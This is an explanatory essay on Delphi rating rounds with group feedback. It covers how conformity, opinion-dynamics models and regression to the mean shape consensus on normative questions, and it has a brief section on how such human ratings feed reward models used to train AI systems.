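# Repeated rating rounds with group feedback on normative questions, and how conformity shapes the consensus

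## How repeated rating rounds work

The Delphi method is a way to collect a group's judgements without bringing its members together to talk. Each member answers a questionnaire in private. An organiser summarises the answers, usually as a median and a measure of spread, sends the summary back, and asks everyone to answer again. Most studies run two or three rounds. Researchers first used the method for forecasts and other estimates of fact, but in medicine and education they now often use it for normative questions, such as which results of a treatment matter most or which skills a professional ought to have. The answers usually converge over the rounds. The value of the final agreement depends a good deal on why they converge, which cannot be determined from the numbers alone.

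### Origin at RAND

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, trace the name to Project Delphi, a study of expert opinion that began in the early 1950s with sponsorship from the United States Air Force. The experts had to choose the best American industrial targets from a Soviet planner's point of view and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The alternative was to collect data at great expense and build a computer model almost too big for the machines of the time, and its results would still have depended mainly on guesses about Soviet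 intelligence and policy. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Civilian users adopted the method after RAND published a long-range technological forecast in 1964.

The Delphi method was designed to avoid the faults of committees. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, listed three faults that psychologists had found in face-to-face groups. The member who talks most tends to have the most influence on the group, but such influence has no significant correlation with competence. Much of what people say in a meeting is "noise", meaning it is irrelevant or redundant. Groups also place a high value on compromise. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, matched a design feature to each fault. Anonymity weakens the dominant member's influence, since nobody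 knows who gave which answer. Controlled feedback reduces noise by passing all communication between members through the organiser. A statistical group answer, such as the median of the final round, eases the pressure to conform, because it takes every member's answer into account even if opinions still differ widely.

RAND's researchers did not require unanimity, and Dalkey called a spread of opinions on the last round the normal outcome. Many later users have wanted more agreement, which is a considerable change of purpose for a procedure whose features have stayed much the same. For example, MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025), in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, describe reaching consensus as the goal of a Delphi study.

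### One cycle, step by step

For example, many groups use a Delphi to decide what goes into a core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of results that every trial in a field of medicine should measure. Trials are hard to compare without such lists. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of 10,000 schizophrenia trials that together had used 2,194 different measurement scales.

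The organiser first chooses a panel, which determines whose judgement counts. MacFarlane and Zierhut report that panels typically have between 10 and 100 members, though reviews of health research have found panels as small as three and larger than 1,500. Organisers usually pick people for their experience, reputation or affiliation, and then ask them to nominate others. When panels rate how important something is, the result depends partly on who was chosen. Williamson and colleagues point to three studies in which patients gave outcomes higher average scores in the first round than health professionals did, so the proportion of patients on a panel can shift the combined result before anyone sees feedback.

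A classic Delphi opens with a round of free suggestions, which the organiser turns into a list of items to rate. Many projects skip that round and take the list from published research, which risks missing what practitioners know but have never written down. An item might read: "How important is it to measure fatigue in trials of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis?" Panels for core outcome sets commonly rate items on a nine-point scale, where 1 to 3 means of limited importance, 4 to 6 means important but not critical, and 7 to 9 means critical.

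In the first round, members rate alone and do not see each other's answers. Some questionnaires include an "unable to score" option. In a project on ear disease in children with cleft palate, for instance, some speech and language therapists chose not to score the more clinical outcomes.

Some organisers summarise the ratings for each item with a median or mean, often adding the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the ratings. Others report the percentage of members who chose 7 or more, or draw a histogram of all the scores. If a panel contains distinct groups, such as patients and surgeons, the organiser can show each member one pooled summary, a summary of the member's own group only, or a separate summary for each group. A pooled summary hides any difference between the groups.

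The next questionnaire shows each member the summary of the group's ratings, often beside the member's own earlier score, since weeks may have passed. It may also include written reasons, which were central to the RAND version. Dalkey describes an exercise in which members whose answers lay far from the median, for example outside the interquartile range, had to justify them. The organiser summarised and circulated the justifications, then collected counter-arguments and circulated those too. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes four successive questionnaires for this process. Recent studies often give less feedback. In a review of palliative-care studies that MacFarlane and Zierhut cite, 27% gave only numerical feedback, 20% gave only comments and 13% gave both. Their guide also cites a review in which 55% of studies did not report whether the panel received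 any feedback, which makes it hard to tell what could have changed members' ratings.

Suppose ten people rate fatigue at 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 7, and the middle half of the ratings runs from 6 to 8. After seeing this, only three people change their ratings in the second round, each by one point. Two go from 6 to 7, and one goes from 3 to 4. The median is still 7, but the interquartile range has halved, from 2 points to 1.

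Most organisers fix the number of rounds beforehand, usually at two or three. MacFarlane and Zierhut note that there seems to be no empirical rationale for this number, though panellists' fatigue is a practical reason to limit the rounds. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) gives some early support for stopping soon, reporting that the spread of responses in RAND's own exercises narrowed mainly between the first and second rounds. Other organisers continue until the ratings meet a criterion, usually consensus or stability.

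### Consensus, stability and the policy Delphi

A consensus rule is a threshold at which the organiser declares that the panel agrees on an item. A widely used rule for core outcome sets includes an outcome when at least 70% of members rate it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3. Williamson and colleagues reason that a clear majority should want the outcome on the list and only a small minority should think it of little importance. The reverse rule excludes an outcome when at least 70% rate it 1 to 3 and fewer than 15% rate it 7 to 9.

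In the first round, 60% of the ten people above rate fatigue 7 or more, and the rule rejects it. In the second, two people move from 6 to 7, which raises the share to 80%, and the rule accepts it. This kind of rule is very sensitive to moves between 6 and 7 but unaffected by moves from 7 to 9, so a small pull toward the median can change the official result when most opinions have hardly changed.

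Projects define consensus in many ways. Williamson and colleagues describe one that required 75% of members to rate an item 7 to 9 and another that required 60% to do so in at least three of four stakeholder groups. A third project they describe applied the 70% and 15% thresholds to patients and clinicians separately, but also accepted any item that 90% of either panel rated 7 to 9. Other organisers use the median, a fall in variance, or the percentage of members who choose the same answer. MacFarlane and Zierhut report that one review counted 33 methods in 126 studies. They also describe a reanalysis by Grant and colleagues, who applied 25 published definitions to several existing sets of Delphi ratings and found that 0% to 84% of the items reached consensus, depending on the definition. An organiser who picks the definition after seeing the ratings can therefore pick the result too. In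 a review of nursing education, only 45% of studies reported a rule set in advance, compared with 88% in palliative care.

Stability differs from consensus because ratings are stable when they change little from one round to the next, whether or not the raters agree. If half a panel rates an item 2, the other half rates it 8, and everyone repeats their rating in the next round, the ratings are stable but there is no consensus. A panel can also meet a consensus rule while its members are still changing their ratings, and another round might strengthen or undo the agreement. In the ideal form of the method, according to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), rounds continue until responses show some stability. Some methodologists therefore prefer to stop when the ratings settle and only then assess how far the panel agrees. A stability criterion might be that an item's mean changes by no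 more than 0.2 points between rounds. Such a criterion needs some care because an average can stay the same while individual ratings change a lot, as in the fatigue example, where the median did not change at all.

Agreement is not always desirable. Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969, and in his chapter of Linstone and Turoff he defines a policy issue as one for which there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". He argues that a decision-maker facing such an issue needs a full list of the options, with the best case for and against each, and does not want the group to decide for her. The organiser therefore recruits people with opposed interests, sometimes specifically to make consensus unlikely. Members formulate the issue, list the options, state their initial positions, give the assumptions behind their disagreements, rate the strength of one another's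 arguments, and then rate the options again. They score desirability and feasibility separately, because an option that many find desirable but few find feasible usually starts a useful discussion.

When the ratings of an item split into two camps, an ordinary Delphi has failed to reach consensus on it. The organiser of a policy Delphi instead treats the split as a finding and tries to work out whether the camps differ because they lack information about the consequences or because their interests conflict. More information may bring the camps together if they lack it, but if their interests conflict, a median between the two camps may describe nobody's view.

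### Estimates of fact and normative ratings

RAND tested the method on questions like "How many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965?" The students who answered did not know the figure but could make an informed guess, and the researchers could look it up. Answers like these are factual estimates. The quantity has a true value, so researchers can measure the error in each answer and check whether a second round reduced the errors. Some factual estimates, such as forecasts, can only be checked later, and some are never checked. Nobody ever tested the answer to the bomb question, but it was still a factual estimate because it was about what would happen.

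When a question has a true numerical answer, at least half the group's answers are also guaranteed to be no closer to it than the median is. If the true number is above the median, this holds for every answer at or below the median. If it is below, this holds for every answer at or above the median. Dalkey treats this as a near-tautology. It requires a true number but no special competence from the group.

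A panelist who answers "How important is it to measure fatigue?" gives a normative rating, which is a score for how good, important, acceptable or appropriate something is. Some of the facts behind the score can be checked, such as how many patients report fatigue and how long it lasts, but the weight that fatigue deserves against pain or survival can't be looked up in any register. Some answers may still be better than others. However, because there is no independent record to score the panel against, nobody can say by how many points the second round improved on the first.

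Dalkey remarked that the managers who draw up a company's objectives would hardly accept that any other list was just as good, so they must presume that theirs is in some sense correct. From the weak assumption that a correct answer exists, he drew three consequences that researchers could test. Individual judgements should not be capricious, ratings should converge when members see feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar judgements. Convergence is weak evidence, because a panel whose members simply copied the median would also converge, even if no correct answer existed. Agreement between separate groups is better evidence, although two groups from the same profession may agree because they share a bias.

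### Why a rater moves

Members who change a rating after seeing the group's may do so for several reasons. Dalkey named three that were "clearly at work" in a Delphi: social pressure, a second look at the problem, and information picked up from the feedback. A second look needs no group at all. For the effect of the group itself, social psychologists distinguish two kinds of influence. Informational influence is movement that happens because a person takes the ratings of others as evidence about the right answer. Pressure to agree is movement in order to fit in or to avoid standing out. (Psychologists call this second kind "normative influence", an unhelpful name where the ratings themselves are normative.)

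A surgeon might rate fatigue at 4 and then see that the group's median is 8. She may move to 7 because she thinks the others, some of them patients, probably know something she does not, which is called informational influence. Or she may move to 7 because she does not want to be the odd one out. In both cases she has conformed, meaning that she moved toward the group's rating because it was the group's, without any new reason about fatigue. If she instead moves to 7 because a patient commented that he lost his job to fatigue, she has a reason about the item itself, but the organiser's spreadsheet contains the same two ratings in all three cases.

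MacFarlane and Zierhut report an argument from earlier work by Rowe and colleagues that a panel shown only means or medians sees too little of the others' reasoning to learn from it, so changes in its ratings more likely come from pressure to agree. This is slightly overstated for questions of fact, where a median alone is decent evidence if the other members are competent. The argument is stronger for normative ratings. A median of 8 shows the surgeon that most of the panel care about fatigue, but it is less obvious why that should change how much weight she gives it, unless she regards the others as better judges of what matters, as she might well do if they are patients.

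Anonymity does not remove all the pressure to conform, either. The panel cannot identify the surgeon, but she can still see exactly how far her rating is from the others. The RAND practice of asking only the outlying members for a justification gives them another reason to move, since a member who moves inside the range does not have to write one. Boredom may also encourage agreement. MacFarlane and Zierhut mention a tendency for panellists, as rounds go on, to agree with the majority to bring the study to a close.

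### From ratings to a trained AI system

AI developers also use people's normative ratings to train their systems. They ask people which of a system's two answers to the same request is better, or ask them to score an answer on a scale. They use a large collection of these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a number, so that the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. Then they have the original system produce new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. People never see most of these new answers, so the reward model's scores are used in place of human ratings. Anything that shifts the human ratings therefore shifts what the system learns to do. If raters on a panel give a blunt answer to a medical question a 4, see a group median of 7 and raise their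 rating to 7, a developer who trains on the second-round ratings will get a system more inclined to be blunt, including with people who were never on the panel.

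## What simple models of the process predict

The surgeon who rated fatigue at 4, saw a median of 8 and moved to 7 covered three of the four points between her rating and the median, or 0.75 of the distance. This fraction describes her move but doesn't explain it. The simplest model of a Delphi assumes that every rater covers the same fraction of the distance in every round. This fraction is the pull, usually written α. Real raters are less uniform, but the model shows how much of a typical Delphi result can appear without anyone reconsidering the item.

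### The pull model

The whole model is one equation:

new rating = old rating + α × (median − old rating)

The median here is the one on display after the previous round. A rater with α = 0 ignores it and a rater with α = 1 adopts it. Subtracting the median from both sides gives:

new rating − median = (1 − α) × (old rating − median)

Each round therefore multiplies every rater's distance from the median, and the gap between any two raters, by (1 − α), so the standard deviation and the interquartile range shrink by the same factor. With α = 0.5, half the original dispersion remains in the second round, a quarter in the third and an eighth in the fourth.

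The median does not change, because everyone moves toward it and nobody crosses it. This holds even if raters have different pulls, as long as each pull is between 0 and 1 and, in a panel with an even number of members, the two middle ratings are equal. The procedure therefore tends to produce a steady median from round to round anyway. The mean moves by the fraction α of its distance to the median in each round, so it converges on the median.

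### A consensus without new information

Suppose ten people rate an item on the nine-point scale, see the median of 7 and respond with α = 0.5. The questionnaire requires whole numbers, and they round halves up.

| | Ratings | Share rating 7 to 9 | Share rating 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 60% | 30% |
| Second round, before rounding | 4.5, 5, 5, 6.5, 7, 7, 7, 7.5, 7.5, 8 | | |
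| Second round, as recorded | 5, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 70% | 0% |

Under the 70% and 15% rule for core outcome sets, the item fails both parts in the first round and passes both in the second, although nobody has learnt anything about it. Before rounding, the mean rises from 6.0 to 6.5 and the standard deviation falls from 2.32 to 1.16.

The two parts of the rule need very different amounts of pull, so opposition can drop out of the count at a much lower α than it takes to add support. With α at just 0.125, the two raters at 3 reach 3.5 and record a 4, which leaves only 10% of the panel in the lowest band. The other part of the rule depends on the rater at 6, who needs an α of 0.5 to reach 6.5.

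Further rounds weaken the 70% threshold even more. If everyone ends at the median, an item passes whenever the first-round median is 7 or more, which requires only about half the panel to have rated it that high. Suppose 51 of 101 panelists rate an item 7 and the other 50 rate it 1. With α = 0.5, all 101 ratings would round to 7 by the fifth round, and the item would pass.

The standard error usually reported with a mean is also misleading after feedback. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, and it indicates how far a panel's mean is likely to lie from the mean of the wider population. In the example it falls from 0.73 in the first round to 0.37 in the second. Without feedback, halving it would take 40 raters instead of ten. The formula assumes that the ratings are independent, but each second-round rating depends partly on the same displayed median.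 A different panel of ten would probably produce a slightly different median, which would shift all ten second-round ratings together. If ratings follow a bell curve, the second-round mean varies from panel to panel about as much as the first-round mean, so the second-round standard error understates the uncertainty by about half.

The model also has no way to correct a mistake. Suppose the organiser reports a median of 4 by error, when the true median is 7. With α = 0.5, the raters at 7 move to 5.5, and 5.5 becomes the true median. If the organiser then reports 5.5, quite honestly, the panel closes in on 5.5 and stays there. Each later round narrows the dispersion further, so the ratings look more and more settled around a number that came from a clerical error. (Researchers have shown people shifted summaries on purpose, for example in *Crowd control* (2020).)

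### How large the pull is

Studies of factual questions support the equation fairly well. In *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013) reanalysed an experiment in which groups of 12 people guessed quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, five times each. When people saw the group's mean between rounds, they changed their guesses in proportion to how far those guesses were from it. This held for all six questions, although the correct answers differed by about ten orders of magnitude. The researchers found no such relation when people saw nothing between rounds.

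Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour*, estimated how strongly other people's answers pulled each participant. The 861 online participants judged the proportions of colours or the number of items in a picture, saw other people's answers, and revised their own twice. The median pull fell from 0.34 after the first feedback to 0.18 after the second in the counting game, and from 0.32 to 0.20 in the colour game. A model that gave everyone the same two typical pulls, one for each revision, had 31% less prediction error in one game and 18% less in the other than a model in which nobody moves. The team attributed more than two thirds of the remaining error to people's own inconsistency, which no model could predict.

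If all ten raters in the example had the pulls from the counting game, the standard deviation would fall from 2.32 to 1.53 and then to 1.26. The rater at 6 would move only to 6.46, and the item would still fail at 60%. Most individual pulls in the study were below 0.5, so the example assumes a rather strong pull. However, one rater with such a pull is enough for the item to pass, provided that she is the one at 6. Pulls for normative ratings may also be quite different from those for counting games.

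Group feedback still influences people when they answer anonymously. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) had 52 students answer multiple-choice questions anonymously over ten rounds, showing them only the distribution of other people's answers between rounds. This feedback substantially influenced their answers even on logic puzzles, which each student could in principle have solved alone.

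### DeGroot averaging, and the claim that it is rational

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a more general rule. As *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) restates it, each expert sees all the others' opinions and gives a weight to each opinion, including her own, so that the weights add up to 1. Her new opinion is the weighted average. Everyone repeats this step with the same weights. The group reaches consensus if, after some number of rounds, at least one member's first opinion has affected everyone's opinion, directly or through others.

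A pull toward a displayed mean is a special case, in which each rater spreads the weight α equally over the whole panel and puts the rest on her own opinion. The mean then stays constant and the median moves toward it. In the example, the ten raters would move toward 6 instead of 7. With α = 0.5 they would record 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8 in the second round, so the item would fail because only 60% rated it 7 or more. In the third round only 30% would still round to 7 or more, and eventually everyone would rate the item 6. Starting from the same opinions, the panel would therefore accept the item if the organiser displayed the median but reject it if she displayed the mean.

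Averaging also gives extreme raters a lot of influence. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) points out that in DeGroot's model one person can shift everyone else's opinions as far as she likes by moving her own far enough. A nine-point scale limits this, and displaying the median limits it further, since the rater at 2 could drop to 1 without changing the median. Some recent models therefore replace the weighted average with a weighted median, as Mohr, Hjorth and Porter (2026) do in *Long-Time and Short-Time Dynamics in a Weighted-Median Opinion Model on Networks*.

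The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner claimed that this kind of averaging is rational. *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2012) sets out their argument. The weights represent respect, meaning how competent each person thinks the others are on the question. Someone who disagrees with a colleague they respect is in an awkward position, because they think the colleague is usually right about such questions but wrong about this one. Refusing to average is mathematically the same as giving everyone else a weight of zero, which Lehrer and Wagner regard as dogmatism. They conclude that anyone who gives the others some weight should keep averaging until the disagreement is gone.

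For questions of fact, Martini and colleagues find this argument unconvincing. Refusing to average amounts to giving her colleague a weight of zero only if she has already accepted the scheme. She could also resolve the tension by lowering her opinion of her colleague's competence. It is also unclear why she should use this particular average. The ordinary average of 2 and 8 is 5, but their geometric average is 4, and respect alone gives her no reason to prefer either.

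The most important objection for a Delphi is that averaging again after the first round counts the same evidence twice. Raters have already taken the others' opinions into account, so their second-round ratings are mostly new mixtures of the same opinions. Repeated averaging also gives stubborn raters more influence. If one rater starts at 2 and always gives her own rating a weight of 0.9, while another starts at 8 and always weights both ratings equally, they will converge on 3.

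Martini and colleagues nevertheless defend the model for disagreements about values. In these cases, the weights can represent how much a person cares about satisfying the others, and the wish to agree persists after one round. Persistence also shows how strong a preference is. If a friend keeps asking for the Thai restaurant, the others learn that her preference is stronger than theirs and may reasonably give way. Martini and colleagues grant that she may just not care what the others want, but they don't think this makes giving way any less rational.

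This argument works reasonably well for a group of friends choosing a restaurant, and Martini and colleagues say explicitly that it assumes a group for whom consensus is desirable. A panel for a core outcome set is partly in that situation, since it has to end up with one list. But the argument supports the list only as an accommodation between people who want to agree. If a rater changes her score for fatigue from 3 to 5 to accommodate the others, the 5 is not her opinion of how important fatigue is, though later readers will probably assume it is. The argument also starts from people having different amounts of respect or concern for different people, but a rater who sees only a pooled median cannot give a patient more weight than a fellow surgeon.

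### Friedkin and Johnsen's lasting first opinions

In the models so far, a first opinion has no direct effect on later rounds once the rater has revised it. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, assumed instead that whatever produced the first opinion keeps influencing the rater in every later round. The surgeon's training and the patients she remembers led her to a 4, and they still influence her rating after she has seen the median of 8. DeGroot's model is the limiting case in which this lasting influence is zero. When it is above zero, a group can settle into stable disagreement.

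A version for the ten raters might be:

new rating = 0.3 × first rating + 0.2 × latest rating + 0.5 × median

In the second round this gives the same ratings as the pull model with α = 0.5, because the first rating and the latest rating are still the same. In the third round the pull model halves the standard deviation again, from 1.16 to 0.58. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's model it falls only to 0.93, then to 0.88 in the fourth round, and never below 0.87. Most of the movement in their model therefore happens in the second round. A researcher who estimated the pull from their model's ratings separately after each round would get 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.05.

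The falling pulls that Vande Kerckhove and colleagues measured fit this pattern but do not prove it. Boredom, or a sensible reluctance to count the same evidence twice, would also make the pull fall.

A panel can also recover from a false summary if its members keep giving some weight to their first opinions. If the organiser wrongly reports a median of 4 in one round, the true median drops to 5.5, as before. With accurate feedback after that, it rises to 5.95, then 6.27, and eventually returns to 7.

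*Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, describes the first opinion as innate and private, and the changing one as what a person expresses in public. On that reading, a final-round rating mixes a rater's own view with the group's, and her first rating is the better record of what she thinks.

How long a rater's first opinion keeps its influence could depend on the questionnaire. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a variant in which people start each discussion attached to the opinions they held at the end of the last one, which have already moved from their first opinions. The dispersion of opinions can then shrink to zero again. An organiser who reminds raters of their latest score instead of their first may be encouraging this, although that is a guess.

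### Bounded confidence

Bounded-confidence models assume that people ignore opinions too far from their own. In the best-known version, by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, each person adopts the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of their own (*Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, 2023). According to *When open mindedness hinders consensus* (2020), large populations always reach a single opinion if that distance exceeds about 0.2 of the scale, or 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 9. At smaller distances, separate camps can persist.

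To adapt the idea to a Delphi, suppose that a rater ignores the displayed median when it is more than three points away and otherwise moves halfway toward it. The raters at 2, 3 and 3 keep their ratings, and the other seven record 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. The share rating the item 7 to 9 rises to 70%, but 30% still rate it 1 to 3, so the item fails. The standard deviation falls only from 2.32 to 2.13 and never drops below 2.00, however many rounds the organiser runs.

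People who refuse to move can have more influence than their share of the group. Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, modelled negotiations in which a vote follows each round of discussion, and anyone too far from the median result refuses to move in the next round. In their example, one person starts at 1 and four start at 0. If all five are equally willing to compromise, they agree on the average, 0.2. If the outlier refuses to move while she is far from the median, the others keep moving toward her, and the group agrees on about 0.71. This effect depends on the discussion between votes, in which members respond to one another's opinions. In a Delphi that displays only a median, a lone outlier who refuses to move has no such effect, because the median does not depend on how far away she is. She could regain influence if the organiser displays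 a mean or circulates her reasons.

For factual questions, the evidence is against bounded confidence. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017) reports that people gave the group's estimate more weight the further it was from their own, up to a very large distance. This makes sense when guessing a quantity, because a large gap suggests that one's own guess was poor. A large gap between ratings of importance may instead suggest that the other people want different things, which is a weaker reason to change one's rating. So bounded confidence is more plausible for normative ratings than these results imply.

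### Patterns that would tell the models apart

The table applies each model to the same ten raters. The last column shows the results if the organiser falsely reports 4 after the first round and is honest afterwards.

| Model | Standard deviation, rounds 1 to 4 | Who moves | Where the panel's centre ends up after one false summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the median | 2.32, 1.16, 0.58, 0.29 | Everyone, in proportion to distance | Median 5.5 instead of 7 |
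| DeGroot, with a displayed mean | 2.32, 1.16, 0.58, 0.29 | Everyone, in proportion to distance | Mean 5 instead of 6 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 2.32, 1.16, 0.93, 0.88 | Everyone, but mostly in round 2 | Median returns to 7 |
| Bounded confidence | 2.32, 2.13, 2.06, 2.03 | Only raters near the median | Median 5.5 instead of 7 |

Dalkey's observation that opinions at RAND converged mainly between the first and second rounds does little to distinguish the models. Even the pull model produces its largest drop in dispersion there, because there is more dispersion left to remove. The ratio of each round's standard deviation to the previous round's is more useful. A constant ratio favours the pull model or DeGroot's, and a ratio that climbs toward 1 favours Friedkin and Johnsen's. Bounded confidence is easier to detect by plotting each rater's change against her distance from the displayed median.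 Under this model, the changes should grow with distance up to some point and then drop to zero.

These checks require each member's ratings from every round, and distinguishing the pull model from Friedkin and Johnsen's requires at least three rounds. With two rounds, both models can fit the data perfectly and still make different predictions about whether a third round would bring the panel much closer together.

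Even a model that fits the ratings well would not show why people changed them. Friedkin and Johnsen themselves warn that it is "seriously misleading" to interpret an effect of the peers' mean opinion as conformity to a norm, because the same effect can occur in groups whose settled opinions are widely scattered. Some of the change may not come from the group, since extreme ratings tend to be less extreme when people are asked again, whether or not they have seen a summary of the group's ratings.

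## Telling conformity from other causes of change

People often give a different rating when asked the same question twice, even if they have learnt nothing in between. The surgeon who rated fatigue at 4 might rate it at 5 a month later because she answered in a hurry the first time. If the group's median is 8, her new rating looks like a move toward the group, although the group did not influence her.

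### Other reasons to move

A rater may change her rating between rounds for reasons other than conformity. One is noise, meaning anything that affects a rating on the day and probably won't affect it in the same way again, such as haste, mood, or wavering between a 4 and a 5. She may also have second thoughts, for instance because she remembers a patient whom fatigue had kept out of work. She may come to understand the item better, having first taken "fatigue" to mean sleepiness. Or another member's comment may give her a reason she hadn't considered.

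Causes other than conformity can move a rating in any direction, but often toward the median. Someone who misread an item has probably given it an unusual rating, so correcting the mistake brings her rating closer to the others. Written comments tend to favour the majority's view because more people hold it, unless the organiser asks only the outlying members for reasons, as RAND did.

### Regression toward the mean

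Noise alone makes extreme ratings tend to be less extreme on a second asking, an effect called regression to the mean. An extreme rating is more likely than a middling one to include noise that pushed it away from the average, and the same noise rarely recurs. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, report that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only people they selected by their first measurement. An organiser who checks whether the outliers have moved toward the group is selecting people in this way.

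How far ratings regress toward the mean depends on the correlation between the first and second ratings. If the ratings are equally spread out both times, a rater's second distance from the group mean is, on average, her first distance multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.7, raters who start 3 points from the mean end up 2.1 points from it on average, which is 0.9 points closer even without any feedback.

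Suppose raters start 3 points away from the group's ratings, see those ratings, and move 1.5 points closer. Dividing 1.5 by 3 gives a pull of 0.5. But they would have moved 0.9 points closer without feedback, so feedback accounts for only 0.6 points, which is a pull of 0.2 (or 0.29 as a share of the 2.1 points that would have remained). With a pull of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the ten raters who passed the 70% consensus threshold would have stayed at 60%, and the item would have failed.

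Regression to the mean is weaker when people remember their first answer and repeat it. Displaying each member's earlier score probably also weakens it, because noise in the first rating then carries over into the second.

### Moving inward without narrowing

Noise of constant strength moves extreme raters inward but does not narrow the group. Imagine eight raters, four with a settled opinion of 5 and four with a settled opinion of 7. Whenever they answer, each is equally likely to land one point too low or one point too high. A typical pair of rounds with no feedback looks like this:

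| First rating | Number of raters | Their second ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4, 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4, 6, 6, 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 6, 8 |

Two of the four extreme raters moved to the median of 6, and none moved further from it. Two of the raters who began at 6 moved out, one to 4 and one to 8. The second round therefore has the same distribution as the first, with two 4s, four 6s and two 8s. The standard deviation is 1.41 in both rounds, whereas a pull of 0.5 toward the median would have halved it.

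Economists have repeatedly mistaken regression to the mean for convergence. In *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (1992), Friedman discusses a 1933 review in which the statistician Harold Hotelling criticised a book claiming that businesses converge on mediocrity. Later researchers tested whether poor countries catch up with rich ones by checking if countries with low starting incomes grow faster. *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (1993) showed that this pattern can occur even if the spread of incomes never changes. Similarly, in a Delphi, noise alone can make raters' changes proportional to their distance from the centre, as the pull model predicts. If the correlation between rounds is 0.7, the apparent pull is 0.3.

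Friedman's remedy is to relate the changes to the final levels instead of the initial ones. Cannon and Duck (2000) defend it against a critic in *Galton's Fallacy and Economic Convergence*. An organiser could take the raters who end up far from the centre and look at where they started. If only noise is at work, they started closer in, on average, as in the table. If they started further out, the group has narrowed. But this test can miss a modest pull. With a correlation of 0.7, the pull would have to exceed about 0.3 for the test to detect it, so comparing the standard deviations of the two rounds is simpler and more sensitive.

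Narrowing does not prove conformity either, because ratings can also become less noisy. If members understand an item better the second time, fewer of them will give stray ratings. But with a correlation of 0.7, noise makes up 30% of the variance, so removing all of it would reduce the standard deviation by only 16%. If a panel's standard deviation halves, something else has also happened. Members may have conformed, they may have reached similar views by thinking again, or the outliers may have dropped out.

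### Conformity to ratings nobody saw

Psychologists encountered the problem in a popular design for studying conformity. Participants rate the attractiveness of a series of faces, and after each rating they see what a group of other people supposedly gave. Around half an hour later, they are unexpectedly asked to rate all the faces again without seeing the group's ratings. The computer makes up each group rating by adding a few points to the participant's own rating or subtracting a few. On an eight-point scale, a participant who gives an 8 can therefore only see a lower group rating, and one who gives a 1 can only see a higher one. High ratings tend to fall the second time anyway and low ones tend to rise, so regression to the mean can be mistaken for conformity.

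Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, ran the experiment without the feedback. They told 13 students that a group rating was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. The computer still generated a rating for each of the 280 faces, and in the standard analysis the students appeared to conform to these hidden ratings. The regression coefficient linking the students' changes to the hidden ratings was 0.082 and highly significant. When Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating, it fell to 0.005, indistinguishable from zero. They did not conclude that earlier findings of conformity were wholly an artefact, and they acknowledged that withholding the group's rating may have made the students less sure of their own.

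Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, then measured how much of the apparent conformity was real. They randomly assigned 54 women to rate 180 faces with or without seeing group ratings. Ratings shifted toward the group's in both halves of the sample, with an effect size (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.66 among women who saw the group ratings and 0.50 among those who did not.

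Schnuerch and colleagues also used the ratings of the women who saw no feedback to correct for regression to the mean. For every point by which one of these women's first rating of a face exceeded her own average across all faces, her second rating fell by 0.374 points on average. The researchers subtracted this expected change from the changes of the women who had seen feedback. If one of them rated a face 2 points above her average and later lowered it by 1 point, regression would account for 0.75 of the drop and the group for 0.25. The correction reduced the mean conformity score, which was based on the correlation between the group's deviation and each woman's changes, by more than half, from 0.235 to 0.100, still clearly above zero.

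The same correction completely removed the effect among the women who had seen no feedback. This was a fairly easy test, because the 0.374 came from those same women. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that their method assumes equal regression with and without feedback, an assumption that needs more testing. It would fail if, for example, seeing a second number made people more likely to forget their own.

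Adjusting for the first rating can remove some of the real conformity. People who have just given an extreme rating may pay closer attention to the group's feedback, and if so, part of their conformity is related to their first rating and is removed with it. More elaborate statistics do not necessarily help when there are only two rounds. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) notes that latent change score models, which psychologists now use widely to study change, are also susceptible to regression toward the mean in that case.

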